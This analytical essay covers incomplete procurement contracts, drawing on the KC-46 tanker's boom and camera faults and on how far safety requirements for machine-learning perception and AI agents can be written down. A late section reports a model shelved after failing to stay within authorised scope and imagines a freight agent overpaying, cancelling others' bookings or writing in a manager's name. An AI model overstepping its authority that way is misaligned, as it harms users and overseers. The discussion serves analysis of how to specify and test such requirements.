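Two thirds of the surveyed projects had a clause for liquidated damages, a sum the two sides fix in advance for a particular failure, such as late delivery. On eight projects, difficulties with acceptance contributed to a delay and to the ministry's decision to claim. The ministry did not pursue general damages, which a court assesses after the failure, on any surveyed project.

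A warranty requires the supplier to fix faults that appear within a set period. Just over a quarter of the projects had one, and the ministry had to invoke all of them, with mixed success. This suggests that warranties would have been useful on the other projects too, unless the ministry had asked for them only where it expected trouble.

A warranty can also run out before the buyer can use it. The ministry accepted the naval supply ship Fort Victoria in March 1993, almost three years late and with some 13,000 defects, half of them insignificant. The yard finishing the ship was about to close, so the ministry wrote off the less serious defects and held back £5 million to pay for the rest. It then paid the £5 million to the builder by mistake and took several months to get it back. Repairs to known defects took up the twelve months of the guarantee, and the ship did not become operational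 until May 1994. The guarantee had expired by the time faults emerged in operation, and these cost the ministry about £1.4 million. A guarantee that started with the ship's first operational voyage would have covered them.

The law sometimes supplies a term that the contract lacks. Under section 14 of the UK's Sale of Goods Act 1979, if a business buyer tells a seller what the goods are for, the goods must be reasonably fit for that purpose. This duty does not apply if the buyer did not rely on the seller's skill or had no good reason to. The American Uniform Commercial Code has a similar rule. Businesses can exclude the term by contract, although in Britain the exclusion must be reasonable.

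A detailed specification can weaken this protection, because it suggests that the buyer relied on its own engineers. In *Cammell Laird v Manganese Bronze* (1934), a shipbuilder specified some features of two propellers and left others to the manufacturer. One propeller was too noisy to use on its ship. The House of Lords held the manufacturer liable because the fault lay in the part of the design left to it.

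American law protects the supplier when the fault lies in the buyer's part of the design. George Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard and relocated a section of sewer exactly as the government's plans required. The plans did not show a dam in a connecting sewer. The dam later diverted storm water into the new section, which burst and flooded the site. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor who must follow the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. The contract had required Spearin to inspect the site and check the plans, but the court held that this did not shift the risk to him.

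The Spearin doctrine applies to design requirements. If the buyer states only a result, the supplier chooses the design and generally takes the risk that it won't work. British courts may hold the supplier to a promised result even when the buyer also prescribed a faulty standard, as they did with E.ON's wind turbine foundations. An American buyer who prescribes a design should therefore consider who will pay if it is wrong, as well as how long the design takes to write.

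### One tanker, two faults

The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker allows a rare comparison between a requirement the contract stated and one it left out, both for the same job on the same aircraft.

The KC-46 refuels other aircraft in flight. An operator extends a boom, a rigid telescoping tube, into a socket on the receiving aircraft. On older tankers, the operator watches through a window at the back, but the KC-46 operator sits near the cockpit and uses cameras and a screen, together called the remote vision system.

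Boeing won the contract in February 2011 with a tanker based on its 767 airliner. According to GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019), the Air Force chose a type of fixed-price contract because it thought the project fairly low-risk, since Boeing would mostly be adding mature military technology to an existing aircraft. If development cost more than a target, the government would pay 60 per cent of the excess and Boeing 40 per cent, until the price reached a ceiling of $4.9 billion. Boeing would pay everything above that. This kind of contract suits a simple project, by Bajari and Tadelis's reasoning, but the refuelling system turned out to be very complex.

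In test flights, glare at certain sun angles could make the receiving aircraft wash out or black out on the operator's screen. The screen also gave too little sense of depth. The boom sometimes hit an aircraft outside its socket without the operator noticing, and such contact can damage the coating that hides a stealth fighter from radar. The contract required sufficient visual clarity in all lighting conditions. Boeing adjusted the software, but the Air Force was still not satisfied. Boeing then agreed to redesign the system and refit every aircraft at no cost to the government.

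The boom was also so stiff that pilots of light aircraft needed extra thrust to compress it and stay in position. When the boom disconnected, that thrust could make the aircraft lunge forward and hit it. The risk was worst for the A-10 attack jet, whose socket is on its nose, in front of the windshield, so the Air Force did not let the KC-46 refuel it.

Programme officials told GAO that the development contract did not specify how much force it should take to compress the boom. Boeing proposed a specification, and the Air Force agreed to it in August 2016, when it approved the first production orders. The boom met that specification, so the Air Force had to pay to redesign it and refit about 106 aircraft. In 2019 the Air Force estimated the total cost at more than $300 million.

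### Why the Air Force agreed to the stiff boom

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force Systems Engineering Processes* (2021) blames how the programme office managed the boom's development. In 2011 a review team decided that the boom needed no special scrutiny because Boeing was basing it on the proven boom of an older tanker, the KC-10. But the design Boeing presented a year later, unlike the KC-10, used a computer to measure and control the forces on the boom. The programme office did not repeat the review, and Pentagon policy did not require it to.

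The office also cut the flight tests. Its test plan called for a range of speeds, altitudes and weights, but in 2016 it tested the A-10 at only one combination of speed and altitude, with no fuel tanks or weapons under the wings. It kept to the reduced programme even though the boom had already proved too stiff with a C-17 transport that January. Boeing modified the boom, which then passed the easier tests, but the problem returned in fuller trials in 2018.

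The two accounts differ. The DoD Inspector General says that in early 2016 the boom needed more force than the "system performance specification" required, which implies that a figure existed. The officials who spoke to GAO said the development contract contained none. They may have been talking about different documents, or the Air Force may have had a figure and relaxed it when it accepted Boeing's proposal. If the Air Force did relax it, the $300 million would be paying for something close to a concession as well as an omission.

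The way the Air Force paid Boeing may have contributed to the trouble. Progress payments depended on the costs Boeing had incurred, not on how well the aircraft performed. By November 2015, the Air Force had made 80 per cent of the allowed progress payments for the four development aircraft, but Boeing had completed only 15 per cent of the flight test points. Roughly as Holmström and Milgrom would predict, once Boeing had won the production orders, it concentrated on finishing aircraft and on the tests it needed for delivery, which would bring in more money. Officials would have preferred more work on certifying the aircraft the tanker was meant to refuel.

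Boeing's contract required it to deliver 18 aircraft by August 2017 but did not set a delivery period for individual aircraft, so the Air Force could not tell when to train pilots and mechanics. Officials called this an oversight. The effort of drafting probably doesn't explain the gap, since a sentence about delivery would have been easy to write and needed no special foresight.

### What happened to the two repairs

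The vision clause proved less secure than it seemed in 2019. Boeing would not accept paying the whole cost of developing and fielding a new system, and the two sides reached an impasse. According to GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022), they settled it in April 2020 by agreeing on a new design, provided the Air Force paid for any design changes after a formal review. GAO considered this effectively a reversal of the original terms.

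The Air Force also gave up some of its leverage that month. It had been withholding 20 per cent of the price of each aircraft until Boeing fixed the faults, but it released $882 million of this money to help the company with supply problems during the pandemic.

In October 2021 the Air Force postponed the end of the design review, partly because some of the infrared cameras would not meet requirements. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Boeing was still responsible for the full cost of developing, testing, certifying and producing the new system. This is consistent with the 2020 agreement if the Air Force has not needed further design changes, or if the two sides have since revised the terms.

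The estimate for the boom rose to about $359 million by December 2020, with $140 million for the redesign and $219 million for the refit. This time the Air Force agreed to pay Boeing on a cost-plus basis for designing, building and testing the new boom, as Bajari and Tadelis would recommend for work with so many unknowns.

The Air Force also paid for the delay. Because of the faults in the refuelling system, it put off buying nine aircraft until later years, when they would cost more. GAO put the extra cost at $772.5 million, more than twice the estimate for the boom. Even if a supplier pays for every repair, the buyer usually has to manage without the product in the meantime.

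Neither repair had reached the fleet by late 2026. On 25 November, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* that the Air Force had placed its last order under the 2011 contract. Boeing had delivered 116 of the planned 188 aircraft. The new vision system, originally due in October 2025, had been delayed to 2028, and Boeing was still working on the boom's stiffness.

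In June 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Congress that the vision system problem had been solved, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). He presumably meant that the new design works, since no operational tanker is due to get it before 2028. Taylor (2026), in *KC-46 tanker upgrades to be accelerated by U.S. Air Force, Boeing*, reported a plan to refit the fleet in seven years instead of 13, which would still take until about 2035.

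| | Vision system | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement in the contract | Sufficient visual clarity in all lighting conditions | No figure for the force needed to compress it, according to officials |
| Who was to pay for the repair in 2019 | Boeing | The Air Force, over $300 million |
| Later change | Air Force to pay for design changes after a review | Estimate rose to about $359 million |
| Position in November 2026 | New system due in 2028 | Not yet fixed |

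The requirement for visual clarity saved the Air Force a lot of money, but it did not get a working system any sooner. A single comparison can't prove much, since the vision system may have been harder to fix.

### Longer specifications or better terms for change

The boom is a good argument for a fuller specification. Suppose working out a maximum force and putting it in the contract would have cost $100,000. With $300 million at stake, the clause would have been worth writing if the chance of a stiff boom was at least one in 3,000. This calculation overstates the case for the clause, because in 2011 nobody knew which of thousands of possible figures would matter, and Boeing might have disputed this requirement too. But the KC-46's boom takes more force to compress than the booms on the two older tankers, so the drafters could have covered the fault without predicting it by requiring a boom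 no stiffer than the older ones.

Settled requirements also saved money on this programme. By January 2019, the Air Force had lowered its estimate of the programme's total cost by $8.8 billion since 2011, mainly because it had not needed the money set aside for requirement changes and other surprises. The highway study also suggests that settled requirements save money, since bidders charge for changes before they happen.

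A longer specification is not always more complete in a useful way. If its writers are guessing, each wrong guess leads to another negotiation. Suppliers also have to price every clause, and some clauses will draw effort away from things the contract does not measure.

The alternative is to write less about the product and more about what happens when it proves unsuitable. For example, the correction-of-deficiencies clause in the KC-46 contract requires Boeing to pay to fix any aircraft that doesn't meet the contract specifications, so nobody had to list the possible faults in advance. The clause covers aircraft ordered during development, so delays made it more valuable. Under the original schedule it would have covered up to 19 production aircraft, but by 2019 it covered at least 52. The British contract for the Spearfish torpedo had similar terms, which let the ministry test every torpedo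 in water, stop production if the results were poor, and withhold payment until reliability improved.

However, terms like these depend on what the specification requires. The correction clause did not help with the boom because the boom met the specification that the Air Force had accepted. This weakens the case for shorter contracts. A buyer can leave out much of the design but still needs to state clearly each result that matters, or the supplier can charge for every correction as a change.

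The buyer also has to be willing to use its powers. The ministry paid out Fort Victoria's £5 million by accident, while the Air Force chose to release its $882 million, probably for good reasons. A buyer may find it harder to give away the leverage that comes from a possible future order. The Air Force has refused to sign a contract for 75 more tankers until Boeing fixes the faults, according to FlightGlobal's *USAF pauses contract for 75 KC-46 tankers until Boeing fixes deficiencies*. This threat is credible only while the Air Force can wait for new tankers, and many of its older ones date from the 1950s and 1960s.

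For the baggage tugs, the airport could reasonably write out the requirements that protect loaders in full, because it undervalues them in its own calculation. It could also require the new tug to be no worse than the old one in specified respects, which takes little foresight. For its other requirements, it would probably do better to agree on hourly rates for later changes, hold back part of the price until the tugs have worked through a winter, and start the warranty on the first day of live service.

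The supplier will charge for this protection if it understands the risk. Boeing had lost more than $8 billion on the KC-46 by January 2026, according to Trevithick. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called the deal "a bad contract for the last decade", and the company intends to price the next one to make a profit, according to Indian Defense News' *USAF'S Most Advanced Air Tanker Boeing KC-46 Pegasus Has A Big Problem* (2026). An Air Force general told senators in May that he believed Boeing had sold the current tankers at a loss, and that a price covering its costs would be significantly higher.

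## How far can a safety requirement for an autonomous or AI system be written down?

The KC-46 contract could have stated a maximum force for the boom if somebody had thought of it. Some safety requirements for autonomous systems are easy to think of, but nobody knows how to state them completely.

### What counts as a pedestrian?

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the example of a requirement to "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". The distance is easy to specify, but no complete set of conditions defines a pedestrian. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that description leaves out a man in a wheelchair and a woman half hidden by a parked van. A description loose enough to include them may also include a mannequin in a shop window.

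Car makers use machine learning to work around the lack of a definition. Developers collect images, label the people in them, and let a program adjust itself until its output mostly matches the labels. Better detectors have replaced those of 2018, but they don't provide a definition either.

This is a problem for safety standards. ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, assumes that developers specify each component completely and then check it against the specification. Salay and Czarnecki assessed the methods that ISO 26262 recommends for verifying and testing software, giving more weight to those it recommends more strongly. By this weighted measure, only about half still work without a specification.

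*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) suggests that developers could consider the training images detailed requirements. This describes development fairly well, since the images largely determine what the program does. But Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set can't replace a specification, because it is always incomplete. A rule such as "nothing taller than a house is a pedestrian" covers every possible image, including those nobody has taken, while a training set covers only the images it contains. Those images may not represent real road conditions, and dangerous situations tend to be rare in them.

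If the airport put a million labelled images in its contract and the tug then hit a loader in a rain cape, neither side could tell from the images whether the supplier had breached the contract. Industry engineers also take this problem seriously. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists specifiability among seven main challenges for aircraft, trains and cars that use machine learning.

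### Writing down the part that can be written

Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers first ask whether a requirement needs machine learning. If they can specify it completely, they should program it conventionally. If one component has several requirements, they can split off the ones they can specify. For example, suitable sensors and signal processing can detect an obstacle within ten metres without identifying it.

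Developers can also adopt a stricter requirement that is easier to specify. For example, a car that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian, so requiring it to detect obstacles is enough if the aim is to avoid hitting people. The exception is when the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to choose which.

The stricter requirement would suit the baggage tug: "The tug shall stop before touching any object more than 10 centimetres high." It covers a loader walking backwards and a child who has wandered through the wrong door, without naming either. At 15 km/h, stopping for an empty box delays the tug by a few seconds, whereas a car that braked hard for every plastic bag on a motorway would soon cause an accident. On a busy apron, though, something is nearly always in the way, so the tug would often be delayed. The requirement also doesn't cover the arm of a mechanic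 lying under a cart, because the arm is less than 10 centimetres high.

For whatever remains, Salay and Czarnecki recommend writing the strongest partial specification possible, along with requirements for the training data. A partial specification can rule things in or out without defining the whole class. Anything over eight feet tall, for example, is very unlikely to be a pedestrian, though a performer on stilts could exceed that height or the nine-foot limit given earlier in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017). A pedestrian also remains a pedestrian if the image shifts to the right or snow begins to fall. Developers can use such rules to check the training data, test the finished program, and reject implausible answers while the vehicle is driving.

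A rule about arms and legs helps only if the software can find them, and nobody has a complete definition of an arm or a leg either. The software can try to fit a jointed wire-frame model of a body to the image, but developers have to train part of that model from examples too. Partial specifications therefore reduce the reliance on examples but don't eliminate it.

### From a hazard to a number

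Developers using the University of York's AMLAS method start from a hazard and derive measurable requirements for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a car approaching a crossing.

Safety engineers first decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component, and word them without assuming any particular technology. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The engineers then translate this into requirements on the component's output, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 93 per cent, whatever their pose, and placing them within five pixels of their true position in the image. They also write requirements for the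 data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The developers train the component, test it on data not used in training, and test it again inside the whole system. The evidence from all these steps goes into a safety case.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what the explicit requirements cover. The gap widens as designers hand over more of a person's judgement to a machine, because the person never needed written requirements. They add that developers often prefer to leave requirements implicit in the data, which is a particular problem for rare events such as accidents.

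Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and published the whole safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car is about to hit, a learned component checks the camera image for a pedestrian.

| Step | SMIRK's text, shortened |
|---|---|
| Hazards | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian, or brakes hard when it should not |
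| System requirement | Start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirements on the learned component | Identify pedestrians when a collision is less than 4 seconds away, and reject false positives that don't resemble the training data |
| Example of a numerical requirement | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Example of a data requirement | Include pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h |

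SMIRK's figures depend on the car having a driver, who can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can do nothing about a sudden emergency stop. This may be why the component is allowed to miss 7 per cent of nearby pedestrians but to raise a false alarm in only one image per thousand. Missing 7 per cent would be hard to defend without a driver, so an airport that copied these figures for its driverless tug would be relying on a false assumption. SMIRK's requirement for 93 per cent accuracy itself comes from the AMLAS example, much as the AS90's barrel life came from earlier guns, although Borg and colleagues checked that it suited their system.

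Engineers from outside the development team tested the component on about 209,000 images that the developers had never used. They tested the pedestrian detector alone, and then with an anomaly detector, a second program that rejects images unlike the training data.

| Written requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
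| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version meets every requirement as written. Borg and colleagues conclude that the combined version does, but their test for the last row used a limit of 3 per cent, while their written requirement allows only 1 per cent. The baggage tug's test also departed from its requirement, using empty containers instead of full ones. Here the same kind of change happened in a careful project with public documents.

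The averages also don't show how much the effect differed between people. The only man in the test images was a construction worker, whereas the people in the training images wore casual or office clothes. With the anomaly detector added, the component missed him in 2,600 of about 68,000 images, up from 54. For a woman in business clothes, the number rose only from 74 to 87. The detector most likely treated his work clothes as an anomaly. A requirement to recognise people whatever they look like can conflict with a requirement to reject anything unfamiliar, though both are sensible. An airport would have good reason to ask which clothes the training images showed, because everyone near the tug wears high-visibility clothing.

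Borg and colleagues then simulated 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK started braking as soon as it should have in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two, where the pedestrian had started only 15 or 20 metres away. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the software satisfied S, but this didn't prevent the collisions because K includes the distance a car needs to stop.

SMIRK's requirements could be nearly complete because the system only has to work on a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The data had to include "all types of pedestrians", which meant the eight human figures that the team used from the simulator's catalogue, but an airport has no such catalogue of its loaders.

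### What the newer standards add

The first ISO document dedicated to AI safety in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*), came out in December 2024, after AMLAS and SMIRK. It applies to series-production road vehicles, so the airport could borrow from it for a tug but could not assume it fits.

ISO/PAS 8800 relaxes the assumption that troubled Salay and Czarnecki. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), it extends ISO 26262's development process with a life cycle for AI systems. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources from which developers derive the AI system's safety requirements, including the functions the system must perform, a definition of its possible inputs, and shortcomings discovered in operation. New requirements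 can therefore emerge after delivery, which is easier to handle in engineering than under a fixed-price contract.

A written requirement is probably enough for some components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to software that estimates how much charge a battery has left. Charge is a physical quantity, so a contract can state the largest acceptable error even though the software uses machine learning. Pedestrian detection is hard to specify more because "pedestrian" is hard to define than because the system uses machine learning.

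For harder components, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to others the most difficult step, which is turning the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed and gained approval for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The paper points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this step has already been done. The older standards that should explain how to do it are vague, so the BMW team had to develop its own statistical method.

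Werling and colleagues also explain why requiring perfection doesn't help. Suppose a car must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. With enough testing, engineers will always find cases where the car fails. Under ISO 26262, they should fix every error they find, but they can only make such failures rarer. A requirement for perception is therefore incomplete without an acceptable failure rate.

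Another of their examples concerns potholes. Under ISO 26262, engineers look for dangerous departures from a function's description. If the description doesn't require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, driving fast into a pothole is not a malfunction, and the analysis will produce no requirement to prevent it. ISO 21448 covers hazards in the intended function itself, but someone still has to identify potholes as a hazard.

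According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of machine learning but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most cameras in cars now use. In February 2026, ISO gave the document the status code for documents due for revision, so it may soon change.

### What it costs to prove a number

A failure rate in a contract is useful only if somebody can test it. Suppose the airport requires the tug to fail to stop for a person less than once in 1,000 encounters. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n encounters without a failure is

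(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/1,000, the chance of n encounters without a failure falls to 5 per cent when n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 3,000. A tug that did not meet the requirement would therefore have at most one chance in 20 of getting through 3,000 encounters without a failure. If a tug passes this test, the airport can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

As a rule of thumb, the number of trials a system must complete without a failure is three divided by the failure rate to be shown. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials, or about 4,740 if the test allows one failure. At five minutes each, 3,000 trials take 250 hours, which an airport could manage. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million trials, or more than 28 years of testing day and night.

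The supplier may also object to the test. A tug that fails only once in 10,000 encounters, a tenth of the rate the contract allows, still has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A supplier that understands this will want a longer test that tolerates a few failures, or a higher price.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real use, and that the tug stays the same throughout, any of which can easily be false.

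A camera that takes ten images per second produces 3,000 in five minutes, but they may all show the same loader in the same light. SMIRK's test images came from fewer than 2,000 simulated scenarios and only three human figures. Its misses also came in clusters. With the anomaly detector, the component missed about 2 per cent of the pedestrians within 80 metres. Two or more misses occurred in 2.3 per cent of five-image sequences, about six times the roughly 0.4 per cent expected if misses were independent.

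Trials represent real use only if they include each condition about as often as it occurs, or if the tester corrects for the difference. A tester learns little about a loader kneeling in sleet from three thousand runs at a padded dummy on a dry afternoon. Mattioli and colleagues warn that so many factors influence a learned component that, in the worst case, a valid test might need millions of samples. People's behaviour can also change, for example when loaders learn that the tug always stops.

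Software updates are perhaps the most common problem. If the supplier changes the tug's software after 2,000 successful trials, those trials were of a different product. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A tug that fails on average once in 1,000 encounters has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but if the supplier may make a trivial change after each failure and take the test up to ten times in total, the chance of passing rises to about 40 per cent. The contract should therefore state what happens after a failure as well as how many trials to run.

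Good design can reduce the number of trials. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example of a car with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, which brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice respectively. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the failure rates at about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about

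(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ 1,000² = 11 in a million

Testing the whole car without looking inside would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many. But if heavy spray blinded both the camera and the lidar in one encounter out of 10,000, the car's true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, and a test of 1,000 encounters would probably include no such spray. A buyer who accepts this kind of proof should ask what could make two sensors fail together.

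Safety is much easier to prove when a human serves as a fallback. Werling and colleagues suggest that if a driver keeps watching the road, one failure per 1,000 hours might be acceptable for a lane-keeping system, and field tests can demonstrate that rate. Without a driver watching, the supplier has to show a much lower failure rate for the same function.

### Omissions found on the road

Some omissions become apparent only once the vehicle is on public roads. In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

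The missing requirement was one of several causes. The car's safety driver was looking at her phone, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures. But the designers had a false K, in which people cross only at crossings, and no number of tests at crossings would have revealed the error. The AMLAS example would have the same gap if a developer used it alone, because it covers only people on or close to a crossing.

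Stricter requirements can also have gaps. In May 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because the vehicles could hit chains, gates and similar barriers, according to the recall notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo had already updated the software by then. An obstacle is easier to specify than a pedestrian, as Salay and Czarnecki argue, but "obstacle" still has difficult cases. A chain across a car park entrance fills little of the opening, and a closed gate may look like part of the fence behind it. For the tug, the airport could list the thin objects found on an apron, such as tow bars and hoses, and include them in the test.

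A recall fixes every vehicle at once, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of drivers, but until the recall every vehicle has the same fault.

### "Stay within authorised scope"

A safety requirement is harder to write for an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, than for pedestrian detection. Pedestrian detection is a single task, and people usually agree on the right answer, whereas the same agent may fix software and book freight. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the car standard ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete even for language models in vehicles, partly because it has only a few short sections on whether a model's behaviour fits human values. Some of the work of ensuring that fit falls to the company that trained the model, so the car maker depends on assurances about something it did not build.

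Almost any buyer would want to require that an agent stay within its authorised scope, meaning that it does only what its user has permitted. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably done this in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Part of this requirement is easy to write. A contract can list the computers an agent may connect to, the files it may change and the money it may spend, and ordinary access controls can enforce the list from outside the model. The rule "whenever an address is not on the list, do not permit a connection" has the form Jackson recommends for a prohibition. Like the obstacle requirement, it is stricter than what the buyer actually wants but much easier to check.

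The rest depends on what the user meant. An agent that books freight needs permission to send emails and spend money. Suppose its user asks it to get a late crate onto tonight's flight. She has probably authorised a phone call to the carrier and a modest surcharge, but probably not paying ten times the normal price, cancelling another customer's booking or writing to the carrier in her manager's name, even if the access controls permit all three. A new clerk would understand these limits without being given a list, and no list would cover all the limits a clerk understands.

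The word "reliably" then needs a number, and the calculation for the tug is hard to repeat for a general-purpose agent. The airport can describe the situations in which its tug will meet people, but nobody has a similar description of everything that users will ask an agent to do, so it is unclear what a representative sample of 3,000 tasks would contain. The acceptable failure rate also has to be low, because if copies of an agent carry out a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 breaches of authority every day. Someone then has to judge each case, because a breach of authority is harder to recognise than a collision.

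A buyer can still write a better requirement than "the agent shall stay within its authorised scope" by limiting the contract to one kind of task, such as booking freight, and drawing the test cases from last year's bookings. The buyer then gives up some of the generality that made the agent attractive.

### An AI's objective as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. Both have gaps, so a system that pursues its objective may do something its designers never wanted.

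Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round the vase, even though the employment contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that people dislike breakages, and that an employer or a court would treat care as part of the job. They conclude that human contracts work because laws and social norms fill the gaps, and that AI systems will need some way to learn and apply the same norms.

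The comparison helps explain why a longer list of prohibitions won't solve the freight agent's problem. It also suggests that the buyer would do better to ask how the agent will behave in situations its instructions don't cover.

The comparison with contract theory fails in some respects, because that theory is largely about people with their own aims, whom the other side can influence with pay, penalties and the prospect of more work. A robot that breaks a vase may have no conflicting interest, only a badly written objective, and threatening it with damages would not make it more careful. The remedy is to change its training or its controls, which no employer can do to a worker.

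The robot's ignorance of the norm is also less typical than it was in 2018, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and most current ones could explain why a worker should avoid the vase. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that a model can know a norm and still not act on it. The larger difficulty may be that nobody can yet show how often these models will follow the norms they know.

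The airport's contract with the tug's supplier is incomplete, and so is the objective the supplier gives the tug through programming and training. A court can sometimes fill a gap in the contract with an implied term, such as fitness for purpose, but it can't fill a gap in the objective while the tug is driving towards a loader. The supplier can lose money in court, though, so it has a reason to look for gaps in the objective before the tug is used.

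## What do current contracts for AI require, and what do they leave blank?

Public buyers have begun to write contract terms specifically for AI, and two of the most detailed sets are publicly available. The European Commission offers model clauses that public bodies can attach to a contract for an AI system. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, has a clause for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and most AI agents. Both texts are detailed about documents, data and notices, but less specific about how well the system must behave. The European clauses mostly leave that for the buyer to fill in, and the American clause mostly requires reasonable efforts from the supplier.

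### The European model clauses

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a job or a welfare benefit. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) turns those duties into contract terms. A community of public buyers drafted the first version in 2023 and published this update on 5 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* (2025). The clauses are binding only once a buyer and a supplier sign them. They are a schedule to the main contract, which still has to cover other terms such as price and delivery dates.

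Suppose a city buys a program that flags doubtful housing benefit claims for staff to check. The supplier's main duties would look like this.

| Subject | What the supplier must do | Who decides how much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 2) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before delivery | The supplier, who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
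| Data (Article 3) | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible | Nobody in particular; the test is the system's intended purpose |
| Human oversight (Article 7) | Enable staff to understand, override and stop the system | The buyer, in Annex F, which is optional |
| Accuracy (Article 8) | Achieve an "appropriate level" | The buyer, in Annex G |
| Robustness, safety and cybersecurity (Article 8) | Achieve an "appropriate level" | The buyer, in Annex H |

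Some of these duties are useful as they stand. The supplier must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, and must test it in the city's own offices if the city asks. Testing there could reveal a false assumption about the city, such as that every claimant has a fixed address. The data must also reflect the place and the people the system will deal with. Staff must be able to disregard any result and to stop the system in a "safe state". A buyer would still have to work out what that state is, since the baggage tug, for example, would not be safe if it stopped on a taxiway.

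Under the clauses, the supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and carries out the conformity assessment itself. The clauses also define delivery as the moment the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all the agreed conditions. In the dispute over the Chinook Mk2's software, the organisation responsible for the design also judged the risk acceptable, but the government's own testers disagreed. A city that wants the final decision on whether to accept the system has to write an acceptance test into the main contract.

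After delivery, the city's rights are stronger. The supplier must keep the system in compliance until the contract ends and correct any fault as soon as it has reason to suspect one. The city may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, publish the conclusions and set a deadline for repairs. The city pays for its auditor and normally covers the supplier's reasonable costs, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. But the auditor can only compare the system with what the contract requires, so these rights depend on what the city wrote in the annexes.

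The template also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Its definition of "intended purpose" refers to Annex B, which covers data sets, but the purpose is described in Annex A. This matters because many duties, including those on data and testing, depend on the intended purpose. Buyers who copy the template will also copy the mistake, though it is probably harmless in practice because any court could see what the drafters meant.

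### One line for accuracy

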